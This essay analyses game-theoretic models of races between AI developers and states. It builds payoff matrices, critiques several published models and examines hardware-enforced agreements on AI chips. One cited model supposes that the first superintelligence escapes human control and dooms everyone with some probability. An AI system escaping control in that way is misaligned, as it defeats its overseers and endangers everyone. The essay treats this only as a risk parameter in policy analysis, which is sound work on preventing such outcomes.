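# The limits of game-theoretic models of AI races

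## What a game model of an AI race contains

An AI race is a competition between firms, or between states, to be the first to build an artificial intelligence much more capable than any today. The firms include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the states are usually the United States and China. Being first might bring new markets, military advantage and influence over the rules that others must follow. Going fast might also mean skipping the work that keeps such a system under control, and a disaster with a powerful enough system would harm others besides the developer that caused it. Each developer therefore chooses between racing, which means developing as fast as possible and sacrificing safety, and restraint. How well either choice turns out depends on what the rival does.

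Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A modeller reduces the race to a few players, gives each a short list of options, and assigns each player a number, called a payoff, for what they get from every combination of options. Arguments about whether anyone can stop an AI race often rest on a table of four such combinations.

### Building the matrix

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once whether to race or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. Each values finishing first with a safe system at 100 points, finishing second behind a safe system at 20, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Both believe that the chance of disaster is 10 percent if both hold back, 30 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. A developer that races alone always finishes first. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to finish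 first.

Neither developer knows which result will occur, so each entry in the table is an expected payoff, the sum of each possible result's value times its probability. If both hold back, each has an even chance of 100 or 20, which averages 60, and a 90 percent chance of escaping disaster, so each expects 0.9 × 60 = 54. If only one races, the chance of escaping disaster is 70 percent, so the racer expects 0.7 × 100 = 70 and the restrained rival expects 0.7 × 20 = 14. If both race, the chance is 60 percent, and each expects 0.6 × 60 = 36. Together these form a payoff matrix, with A's payoff first in each cell.

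| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 54, 54 | 14, 70 |
| **A races** | 70, 14 | 36, 36 |

A's best reply to a given choice by B is the option that gives A the highest payoff. If B holds back, A gets 54 from restraint and 70 from racing. If B races, A gets 14 from restraint and 36 from racing. Racing is the best reply in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy for A, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race, and each gets 36. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither can do better by changing its choice alone, although both would prefer the 54 they would each get if both held back.

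All four cells matter to this reasoning, including the ones the players never reach. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the outcomes if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, and favoured building. The memorandum omits the case in which neither country built and, as Jervis remarks, this strongly biased the analysis.

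### Five games from one table

The payoffs above have the order that defines a **Prisoner's Dilemma**: race alone > both hold back > both race > hold back alone. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. The predicted outcome is that both developers race. A bare promise of restraint will not prevent this, because a developer that keeps the promise scores 16 points lower than if it broke it when the rival keeps it too, and 22 points lower when the rival breaks it.

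Changing the payoffs can help, because it changes the game. If racing carried a certain penalty of 17 points, the lone racer would get 53, just under the 54 from mutual restraint, so a developer that was sure its rival would hold back would do the same. A penalty of 23 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) lists subtler ways for states to change payoffs. They can publicise an agreement, so that breaking it hurts them more, or put something of their own at risk, as an ally does by stationing its troops on a threatened frontier.

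If the developers instead believe that the chance of disaster is 50 percent when one races and 70 percent when both do, and nothing else changes, the game becomes a **Stag Hunt**. Each developer most prefers that both hold back, followed by racing alone, both racing, and holding back alone.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 54, 54 | 10, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, 10 | 18, 18 |

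Here each player wants to match the other, and there are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. In Rousseau's version, a group of hunters can catch a stag if all of them stay at their posts. They all prefer stag, but each will chase a passing rabbit if he expects someone else to. Jervis gives reasons why he might expect this: another hunter may misunderstand the situation, lack self-control, or doubt some third member of the party. Voicing any of these concerns makes it more likely that someone will leave his post.

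If *q* is the probability that B holds back, restraint is worth 54*q* + 10(1 − *q*) to A, and racing is worth 50*q* + 18(1 − *q*). Restraint is the better choice when *q* is above 2/3, a threshold called the required trust. The policy for a Stag Hunt is therefore assurance, meaning inspections, open channels and anything else that lets each side see the other holding back. It also helps to reduce the harm to a developer that holds back alone. Jervis points out that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does.

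The order of the payoffs is enough to find dominant strategies and equilibria like the ones above, and Oye holds that it is all that matters in a game played only once. But a developer that is unsure of its rival also needs to know how large the payoffs are. If the chance of disaster in a two-sided race were 60 percent instead of 70, the order in the Stag Hunt would stay the same, but the required trust would rise from 67 to 78 percent.

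With the original numbers, the game becomes **Chicken** if the players believe that only the two-sided race is really dangerous, with a 90 percent chance of disaster. Their order of preference is then race alone > both hold back > hold back alone > both race.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 54, 54 | 14, 70 |
| **A races** | 70, 14 | 6, 6 |

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. In both equilibria one developer races and the other gives way, so the developers are likely to struggle over who gives way, with some risk that neither does. The more likely A thinks B is to hold back, the more reason A has to race, and with these payoffs A should race once it thinks B's restraint is more than one-third likely. Assurances that would lead both developers to hold back in a Stag Hunt can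 therefore encourage racing in Chicken. Reducing the lone racer's payoff works better, because restraint would become dominant if that payoff fell below 54.

A game is called **Harmony** when restraint is dominant for both players. The original table becomes Harmony if the beliefs stay the same and the value of second place rises from 20 to 80, as it might if the winner were going to share most of the benefits.

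| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 81, 81 | 56, 70 |
| **A races** | 70, 56 | 54, 54 |

Each developer ranks the outcomes both hold back > race alone > hold back alone > both race, though other rankings also make restraint dominant. Both developers hold back without a treaty, like the convinced free trader in Oye's example who keeps markets open whatever other countries do. The policy is to leave the developers alone, or at most to make sure they understand their own situation. Oye uses a different test for Harmony, which is that a player prefers holding back alone to racing alone. This table fails that test, because holding back alone is worth 56 and racing alone is worth 70. But the players never have to choose between those two outcomes, and dominance determines what they do.

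The last case is **Deadlock**. It returns to the original beliefs and values but adds a factor that the first table left out, which is that people may want advanced AI sooner. We assume this is worth 25 points to each developer whenever anyone races.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 54, 54 | 39, 95 |
| **A races** | 95, 39 | 61, 61 |

In Deadlock, each player ranks the outcomes race alone > both race > both hold back > hold back alone. Racing is dominant, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so there is no agreement for a treaty to protect. The two games look alike from outside because everyone races in both. Oye relays the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to consider Deadlock before puzzling over why parties in conflict missed a common interest. A diplomat who mistakes Deadlock for a Prisoner's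 Dilemma will offer inspections to players who do not want an agreement. The remaining options are to change what the players want or believe, or to make the race itself less dangerous.

Real rivals may have different payoffs. One developer may see the race as a Stag Hunt while the other sees it as Deadlock. Oye counts a situation as Deadlock if even one player prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint.

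### Beliefs, values and the rule that joins them

The five tables differ because one ingredient changed at a time. Changing the beliefs about disaster produced the Stag Hunt and Chicken, changing the value of second place produced Harmony, and adding a term to the sum produced Deadlock. A modeller can get any of these ingredients wrong.

The perception parameters are the numbers that represent beliefs, here about the chances of disaster and the odds of finishing first. They can be wrong because the modeller misjudges what a developer believes or because the developer believes something false. Jervis stresses that decision makers act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from the vulnerability they have. Predicting what a developer will do therefore requires knowing what it believes, however mistaken, while advising it on what it ought to do requires the best available estimate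 of the real danger.

The values are the numbers 100, 20 and 0, which measure how much worse losing is than winning and how much worse a disaster is than losing. Two governments could agree on every probability and still be in different games because one regards a rival's victory as tolerable and the other as ruinous.

A game model also contains a payoff rule, the formula that turns beliefs and values into the entries of the matrix. The rule used here multiplies and adds, treats a disaster as equally bad for both developers, and, until the Deadlock table, gives no weight to when the technology arrives. Mistakes in this rule are easy to miss. Someone who doubts the 30 percent can argue for another figure, but the first table left out the 25 points for early arrival, and no survey of the developers' beliefs about disaster would have revealed the omission.

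### From the Cold War to AI

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American policy research institute. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, looked for the game models that are popularly said to have shaped American nuclear strategy and found very few. With a couple of exceptions, substantial models appeared only in the later 1960s, after the main ideas of nuclear strategy were in place, and the peace activist Anatol Rapoport gave Chicken its matrix in 1965. Several earlier tables were not really games, because they used an assumed probability for the enemy's move, as the required-trust sum above does, whereas a game theorist would derive it from the enemy's own payoffs. Jervis and Oye wrote in the 1970s and 1980s, when scholars of international relations were using the matrices to ask how rivals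 with no government above them manage to cooperate. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016, applied the approach to AI by modelling teams that can give up safety for speed. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), also at RAND, modelled two countries such as the United States and China in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, and named both Jervis and Armstrong's team among their predecessors.

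### What such a model is for

How accurate a game model of an AI race has to be depends on its purpose. *Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) gives sixteen reasons for modelling other than prediction. For AI races, it is enough to distinguish between forecasting, stating a condition and illustrating an argument.

Forecasting is the most demanding use of a game model. To predict that A and B will race, a modeller needs to know how A and B themselves rank the outcomes, a payoff rule that resembles how they decide, and a list of the options they really have. Quandt (1961), in *On the Use of Game Models in Theories of International Relations*, judges a descriptive model by whether it yields testable propositions. A model that only prescribes must instead be judged by whether anyone could carry out the prescription.

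A condition requires fewer assumptions, because it leaves some of the numbers open. In the first table, suppose that B holds back. If racing alone were no more dangerous than mutual restraint, it would bring A 90 points instead of 54, a gain of 36. Restraint is therefore A's better reply if the expected loss from the added danger exceeds 36 points, which happens once the chance of disaster from racing alone passes 46 percent. A modeller can state this without knowing how dangerous A believes racing alone to be. The figures still depend on the payoff rule and on the values and beliefs held fixed. If the chance of disaster under mutual restraint were 20 percent instead of 10, the threshold would be 52 percent. The main result of Abraham and colleagues is a condition of the same form, that racing is dominant when the expected gain from a better chance of coming first is larger than the shared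 loss from rushed development.

A game used as an illustration can have almost any payoffs, as long as they are in the right order. The chapter *Game Theory* in a textbook on AI safety uses the Prisoner's Dilemma this way, to explain how a race can continue even if all the parties agree that it risks catastrophe. The matrix proves that this is possible, whether or not any real developer has such payoffs. Snidal (1985), in *The Game Theory of International Politics*, makes a related distinction between game theory as a theory and games as metaphors. In a metaphor, the parts of the game correspond only loosely to parts of the world, and adding mathematics does not make the correspondence closer.

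A model can serve more than one purpose, and evidence that is enough for one may not be enough for another. Abraham and colleagues derive their condition algebraically. They also conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries design ways to coordinate, grounded in common knowledge of the risks. This conclusion is a forecast, and it holds only if governments see the gains and dangers roughly as the model represents them.

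## Small changes in believed probabilities change the game

Two governments can agree about how an AI race works and still disagree about how likely it is to end badly. Ehrik Aldana's essay *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (The Yale Review of International Studies, 2018) builds a payoff matrix for two states, in practice the United States and China, from 18 perception parameters that include values as well as beliefs. Readers can change one belief at a time in the essay's worked examples, and a change of a few percentage points is often enough to turn one game into another.

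### The payoff rule

In Aldana's model, states choose whether to show restraint by keeping to a joint regime that sets, monitors and enforces safety standards, or to race by developing AI outside it.

The model needs nine numbers for each state. Three are the benefit it would get from a beneficial AI, the harm it would suffer from a harmful one, and its share of the benefits under the joint regime. The other six are the probabilities that its own project, its rival's project and the regime would each produce a beneficial AI, and that each would produce a harmful one. These numbers combine into three quantities.

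- *R* is what the regime is worth to a state, meaning its share of the expected benefit minus the expected harm.
- *v* is what a solo project is worth to the state that runs it. That state keeps the whole expected benefit and subtracts the expected harm.
- *e* is the expected harm to a state from its rival's solo project.

A's payoffs are then as follows, and B's have the same form.

| A's payoff | B holds back | B races |
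|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | *R* | *R* − *e* |
| **A races** | *R* + *v* | *v* − *e* |

A state that cheats by racing alone gets *R* + *v*, because it still draws its share from the regime while secretly running a second project.

If B holds back, racing changes A's payoff from *R* to *R* + *v*, so A should race if *v* is positive. If B races, racing changes A's payoff from *R* − *e* to *v* − *e*, so A should race if *v* is larger than *R*. The harm from B's project affects neither comparison because A cannot prevent it by holding back. In this model, fear of a reckless rival therefore never changes what A does, only whether A would prefer that neither had raced.

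A's estimate of the chance that B will build a *beneficial* AI is listed as a parameter but doesn't enter any of the payoffs. The same is true of B's estimate of A's chance, so only 16 of the 18 parameters matter. Losing to a competent rival therefore carries no penalty in this model, although people who favour racing usually say they fear that outcome.

The game depends on where *v* lies.

| Value of a solo project | Game |
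|---|---|
| *v* is positive and above *R* + *e* | Deadlock |
| *v* is positive and between *R* and *R* + *e* | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| *v* is positive but below *R* | Chicken |
| *v* is negative and below *R* | Harmony |
| *v* is negative but above *R* | Stag Hunt |

### Four games from one example

In Aldana's example of Deadlock, both states value the benefit at 13 and the harm at 7. They think a solo project has a 70 percent chance of being beneficial and a 30 percent chance of being harmful, whoever runs it. They expect the joint regime to be only slightly safer, at 75 and 25 percent, and to split the benefits equally. The joint regime is therefore worth 0.75 × 13 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 7 = 3.125 to each state.

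Suppose a solo project turns out harmful with probability *p* and beneficial with probability 1 − *p*, and everything else stays the same. Then *v* = 13(1 − *p*) − 7*p* = 13 − 20*p*, and *e* = 7*p*. As *p* rises, *v* falls, and the game changes when *v* drops below *R* + *e* (at *p* = 36.6 percent), below *R* (at 49.4 percent) and below zero (at 65 percent).

| *p* | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Game |
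|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 4.9 | Deadlock |
| 40% | 3.1 | 8.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 60% | 3.1 | 4.1 | −1.1 | −3.2 | Chicken |
| 70% | 3.1 | 2.1 | −1.8 | −5.9 | Harmony |

For example, a treaty with enforcement would help if the believed probability is 40 percent, but neither state wants one at 30 percent or needs one at 70 percent.

Suppose an analyst studied both governments and concluded that they put *p* at 45 percent, give or take ten points. That would be unusually precise for intelligence work, but it would not identify which game they were playing, because the range from 35 to 55 percent includes Deadlock, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken.

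Aldana expects Chicken to be rare because it describes a sudden confrontation, whereas states developing a technology keep getting new chances to coordinate. Aldana may be right about the timing, but the payoffs do not make Chicken rare. In this example, Chicken covers almost 16 points of *p*, compared with 13 for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

With *p* back at 30 percent, Deadlock also becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma if both states come to believe that the regime's own chance of harm is below 12 percent, rather than 25 percent. A diplomat facing Deadlock could therefore argue either that racing is more dangerous or that a treaty would work better than the two governments believe. Negotiating a different split of the benefits would not help, because each state would need 68 percent of them to prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

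The essay's example of Chicken lies closer to a boundary between games. The benefit is 10, the harm is 9, and a solo project is equally likely to produce either, so *v* is 0.5. If the probability of harm, *p*, rises from 50 to 53 percent, *v* falls to −0.07 and the game becomes Harmony.

The change in the game's name exaggerates the change in A's incentives. For A, racing against a restrained rival goes from slightly worthwhile to very slightly harmful, a difference that a real government might not notice when mutual restraint is worth 3.6. But A's choice can matter a lot to B even when A is almost indifferent. At 50 percent, A's decision to race lowers B's payoff from 3.6 to −0.9.

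Aldana chose these numbers to illustrate the games, so their closeness to a boundary is not evidence about real states. In the two examples, the bands between boundaries for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are 11 to 19 percentage points wide, so anyone applying the model needs an estimate of *p* more precise than that to identify the game.

### The missing Stag Hunt

Raising *p* in these examples never produces a Stag Hunt. For A to want to match its rival, it must prefer to hold back when B does, which requires *v* to be below zero. It must also prefer to race when B does, which requires *v* to be above *R*. Both can be true only if *R* is below *v* and *v* is below zero, and then *R* is negative as well. (Mutual restraint must also beat mutual racing, but that follows if A thinks the regime is less likely to go wrong than B's own project.)

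So under this payoff rule, a Stag Hunt can arise only if the states perceive the regime itself as a loss, whatever they believe about the danger.

Aldana suggests that Stag Hunts are likely when the perceived harm is much greater than the perceived benefit, and recommends drawing public and elite attention to catastrophic risks. Raising the harm in the Deadlock example from 7 to 40, with the original probabilities, produces a Stag Hunt. Mutual restraint is then worth −5.1 to each state, racing alone −8.0, mutual racing −14.9 and holding back alone −17.1. But if zero stands for a world without advanced AI, both states would prefer that world to the treaty. That option is not in the matrix, because the treaty regime builds AI too.

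In the Chicken example, the same kind of persuasion turns the game into Harmony instead, because once the perceived harm passes 10, *v* is negative while the regime is still worth 3.5. Convincing governments of the danger could therefore leave them with or without a need for assurances from each other, depending on how much safer they expect the regime to be.

The essay's own "Stag Hunt" is also a case of Harmony. Both states put the benefit at 7 and the harm at 17, and the regime would give A 30 percent of the benefits and B 70 percent. The matrix is:

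| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.19, 2.71 | −4.91, 2.51 |
| **A races** | −4.81, −7.49 | −10.1, −10.4 |

Restraint is the dominant strategy for both A and B. If B holds back, A gets 0.19 from restraint and −4.81 from racing. If B races, A gets −4.91 from restraint and −10.1 from racing. If A holds back, B gets 2.71 from restraint and 2.51 from racing. If A races, B gets −7.49 from restraint and −10.4 from racing.

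Aldana ranks the outcomes correctly for a Stag Hunt but adds that cooperation is dominant, which is true only of Harmony. The essay recommends persuading rivals of one's peaceful intent before the opportunity passes, but if cooperation were dominant, persuasion would be unnecessary because each state would hold back even if it were certain that the other was racing.

This Harmony is fragile for a different reason. B thinks its own solo project has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, which makes *v* equal to −0.2 for B. If B thought the chance was 29 percent, *v* would be 0.04, and B would race against a restrained rival. Restraint would still be dominant for A, so the predicted result would change from mutual restraint to B racing alone. This change of one percentage point in a government's opinion of its own engineers would raise its payoff by 0.04 points and lower its rival's by 5.1.

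The essay's Prisoner's Dilemma also has a smaller problem. Under the payoff rule, any three of a player's payoffs determine the fourth, and B's four payoffs violate this. If the error is in B's payoff for mutual racing, that payoff should be 3.4 instead of 2.6. This is more than the 3.2 B gets from mutual restraint, so B would be in Deadlock.

Aldana admits that even states could probably not usefully quantify their own perceptions of capability, risk and benefit, but argues that estimates are still worth making and using despite imperfect information. This is fair when the estimate falls well inside a band. In the Deadlock example, a *p* of 80 percent, give or take ten points, means Harmony throughout, but an estimate of 45 percent with the same margin leaves the policy undecided.

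The model also assumes that each state has perfect information about the other's preferences. That is a strong assumption when those preferences depend on something like B's private opinion of its engineers.

### An agreement enforced by chips

Once two powers have an agreement, either might gain by breaking it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine agreements that would rely on a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could prove what the chip had done or block forbidden work. In their model, either power can secretly violate the agreement to get ahead. When the other detects this, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race begins.

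Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, on the same scale. P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and P(W | D) is the chance that the first side to defect, or break the agreement, goes on to win. Losing the race is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. The agreement is stable if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

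Rearranging this gives the break-even P(doom), above which neither side gains by breaking the agreement:

P(doom) = 1 − 1 / (U(W) × P(W | D)).

The table applies the formula to three values of winning and three chances of success for the first defector.

| Value of winning, U(W) | 50% chance of winning | 75% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | stable at any P(doom) | 11% | 26% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 44% |
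| 5 | 60% | 73% | 78% |

Aarne and Petrie consider it reasonable to assume that U(W) is at most 1.5 and that P(doom) is at least 10 percent, basing the second assumption partly on a survey of AI researchers. With exactly those values, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 percent. They think a higher chance is very unlikely if the chips reveal violations quickly.

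The value of 1.5 for U(W) is a compromise. The paper estimates that U(W) would be somewhere between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and other resources in proportion to their quantity, and near 1 for a state mostly content with its present position. If U(W) is 2, the limit on the first defector's chance of winning falls from 74 to 56 percent. If U(W) is 5, the limit is 22 percent, which is out of reach because even rapid detection only lowers the first defector's chance to about 50 percent. The paper acknowledges that the result is quite sensitive to this number.

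The probabilities also determine which kind of agreement is safer. If the chips only verify what each side is doing, the other side can detect a violation quickly, and the first defector's chance of winning may stay close to 50 percent. Chips that block forbidden work should make violations harder, but a state that found a way around them could build up a lead while its rival's chips still blocked that work. If this raised its chance of winning to 90 percent, and the value of winning were 1.5, the agreement would hold only if P(doom) were at least 26 percent, while the verification agreement would hold even if P(doom) were zero. But Aarne and Petrie warn that verification leaves large amounts of unrestricted computing power in place, so its collapse could start an especially fast and dangerous race, though the extra danger would also discourage violations.

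The paper applies the same reasoning to joining an agreement, and suggests that even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might join. With the paper's illustrative values, though, staying out is worth slightly more to that state than joining (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 for the agreement). The state would join if it put P(doom) above about 17 percent, or if its rival offered a concession that increased the agreement's value by more than 8 percent. The paper raises the possibility of such concessions.

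Aarne and Petrie also claim that an agreement is stable, whatever the first defector's chance of winning, when P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). Their inequality instead gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W) in the worst case, where P(W | D) is 1. The two thresholds are equal only when U(W) is 2. If U(W) is 5, their rule sets the threshold at 20 percent, but the correct threshold is 80 percent. The rule also wrongly implies that a more valuable prize makes an agreement easier to keep. The 74 percent figure is unaffected because it comes from the inequality, which is sound.

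The paper acknowledges that two of its model's simplifications make agreements look more stable than they are. States would probably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by machines, so losing should be worth more than a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit of 74 percent would fall to 68 percent. The model also implies that if P(doom) is high enough, a state would keep the agreement even if it were certain to win the race. In practice, a state that far ahead could give up some of its lead to work on safety. P(doom) would then depend partly on P(W | D), so changing one while holding the other fixed would give the wrong answer.

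### Thresholds in place of predictions

If beliefs are this hard to determine, a modeller can report only the threshold at which the best choice changes, as Abraham and colleagues do, instead of making a forecast.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, uses a threshold to rebut the claim that mutual restraint cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the post's model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If either side builds it, the first such system decides the outcome. It escapes control and dooms everyone with probability *p*, and otherwise lets its builder dominate the loser. If the rival holds back, building is worthwhile only if *p* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad doom is. This threshold is 50 percent if doom is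 exactly as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma below the threshold and a Stag Hunt above it.

This is a good answer to the 50 percent claim, which depends on an unstated view that doom is no worse than winning is good. The post's title makes a further claim about the actual race. To support it, the author suggests that it is conservative to assume doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and mentions two heads of AI companies who have put the danger at 10 percent or more. But under that assumption, 10 percent is exactly the threshold. One commenter points out that a decision-maker might hope for superintelligence to prevent death from ageing, which would make winning worth far more and raise the threshold again.

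Just above the threshold, an agreement is possible only between states that are almost certain of each other's restraint. In this model, a state should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will too is at least (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that required probability is about 90 percent when *p* is 11 percent, 63 percent when *p* is 15 percent, and 44 percent when *p* is 20 percent.

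Medical researchers who combine trials of several treatments can calculate how far an estimate could move before a different treatment came out best. *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* explains that the recommendation is robust if the estimate's whole range of uncertainty lies within those limits, and may not be if the range extends beyond them. *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis* notes that someone still has to judge which evidence might plausibly be biased, and by how much.

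Some results about AI races pass this test. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping a chip agreement, and breaking it first gives only an even chance of winning, then the agreement is stable at any P(doom), so disagreement about P(doom) doesn't affect the conclusion. The 10 percent threshold fails the test. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disaster, so the threshold falls near the middle of expert opinion. Reporting it is useful because it shows the two camps what they disagree about, but it doesn't establish which game the states are playing.

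In the model of Roussel and colleagues, changing the other parameters also moves a threshold enough to matter. The model gives thresholds for *C*, the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. One case the model covers is a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the paper plots. By the paper's formulas, if *C* is above 1.6, each state will pause if its rival does, and if *C* is above 8.9, each will pause even if its rival races. Between those values the game is a Stag Hunt, which the paper calls the world of Trust.

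If the risk from racing is 10 percent instead of 15, the lower threshold rises to 2.2. Two governments that both put *C* at 2 could sustain a mutual pause if they believed the risk was 15 percent, but would race if they believed it was 10. Beliefs about who is ahead matter as well. If the risk is 15 percent and *C* is still 2, but one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races. Roussel's team calls this Subversion.

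Roussel and colleagues do not estimate *C* for any government. They argue from open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes that the perceived cost is rising, and conclude that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Other things being equal, a rising *C* brings a state nearer to the threshold, but without an estimate of *C* we cannot tell how far away the threshold is. They also treat *C* as an objective quantity and leave the effects of differing beliefs about it to future work.

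Aldana's model and the blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* share a threshold but produce different games above it. The threshold is the probability of harm at which racing against a restrained rival stops being worthwhile, which is 10 percent if the harm is nine times the benefit. Above it, Aldana's states are in Harmony if they expect to gain from the regime, while the blog post's states are in a Stag Hunt.

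The difference comes from the payoff rules. In Aldana's model, every solo project brings its own danger, so a state that joins a race makes a disaster more likely. In the post's model, only the first superintelligence matters, so joining adds no danger and gives the state a chance of escaping domination. The post's author accepts, in a reply to a comment, that if the loser's system could also cause doom, the game would be Harmony throughout the upper part of the probability range.

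## Assumptions about who bears the risk and what winning is worth

Abraham and colleagues assume that racing by either country endangers both. In their one-shot model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. That country, the first mover, receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the restrained country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If one or both race, each country also loses *c*, which covers dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and conflict between great powers.

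A loss of this kind separates an AI race from ordinary research competition, where a developer that fails loses only what it spent. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan makes the same change to the theory of investment under uncertainty to explain why the United States and China are speeding up when the standard theory predicts that they would wait.

### A cost that falls whoever wins

Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. One country's payoffs are then as follows.

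| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 60 | 44 − *c* |
| **Race** | 76 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

Racing against a restrained rival adds 16 points to the expected prize but subtracts *c* from the payoff. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if *c* is below 16 and a Stag Hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if *c* is above 16. In general, the threshold for *c* is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

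If its rival races, the country loses *c* whether or not it races too, and racing still adds 16 points. Racing is therefore the best reply to racing whether *c* is 20 or 20,000. Abraham and colleagues observe that in all their games a country that expects its rival to race will want to race too, and use this to argue for ways of verifying restraint. But in the one-shot game, this result follows from how they assign *c*, and nothing about AI requires it.

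The penalty also fits badly with another part of their model, in which the baseline pace produces a lower-risk AGI and acceleration produces a riskier one. With these numbers, a restrained country beats a racing rival three times in ten. In those cases the AGI that arrives should be the lower-risk kind, yet the model still subtracts the full *c* from both countries' payoffs.

Suppose instead that *c* falls only if a racing country finishes first.

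| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 60 | 44 − 0.7*c* |
| **Race** | 76 − 0.7*c* | 60 − *c* |

If a rival races, holding back now removes 30 percent of the expected cost, because the safer project might win. That reduction outweighs the 16 points given up when *c* is above 53.3. If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice only when *c* is below 22.9. The altered model is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when *c* is below 22.9, a Stag Hunt between 22.9 and 53.3, and Harmony above 53.3. The next table shows the required trust as percentages.

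| Shared cost, *c* | Original model | *c* falls only if a racer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 20 | Stag Hunt, 80% | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 40 | Stag Hunt, 40% | Stag Hunt, 25% |
| 60 | Stag Hunt, 27% | Harmony |

When the harm from a disaster, *c*, is 20, the original model implies a policy of assurance and the altered one implies enforcement. When it is 60, the original still implies assurance, but in the altered model neither country needs assurance. In the original, the trust a country needs in its rival before it will hold back is 16 divided by *c*. Racing is still the best reply to a rival that is certain to race, but a country that feared a very large disaster would hold back on slight evidence that its rival might do the same.

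The original assumption has some merit, because tension between great powers could lead to war during the race, whoever was going to finish first, and Abraham and colleagues include that danger in *c*. In reality, the cost probably depends partly on who wins. Only the part that depends on the winner can make restraint the best reply to racing, and with these numbers that part alone would have to exceed 53.3.

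That changes if a second racer makes the race itself more dangerous, which Abraham and colleagues list among their model's limitations. Suppose the shared cost is 10 if one country races and 30 if both do. Racing alone is worth 66, mutual restraint 60, holding back alone 34 and mutual racing 30, and this order of payoffs makes the game Chicken. If *c* is the same whether one country races or both do, Chicken could arise only if *c* were negative, which Abraham and colleagues dismiss in their appendix as implausible.

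Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned jointly with RAND, includes a paper by Sarah Kreps on how accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. If the gain in stability outweighed the other dangers, *c* would be negative, and with the numbers above the game would be Deadlock.

### A danger that depends on the winner

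Roussel and colleagues assume that the risk of disaster depends on the winner's safety level. Each state chooses a safety level, *s*, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races, and the winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A safe win is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a disaster is worth −*C* to both states.

A state that cuts corners also gains speed. If *P* is its chance of winning when both states make the same choice, racing against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by *e*^*b*, where *b* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. The last symbol, *σ*, stands for technological uncertainty. Pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival if

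*C* ≥ (1 − *P*) × (1 − *e*^−*b*) × *W*/(1 − *s*) − 1,

and the best reply to a racing rival if

*C* ≥ (1 − *P*) × (*e*^*b* − 1) × *sW*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

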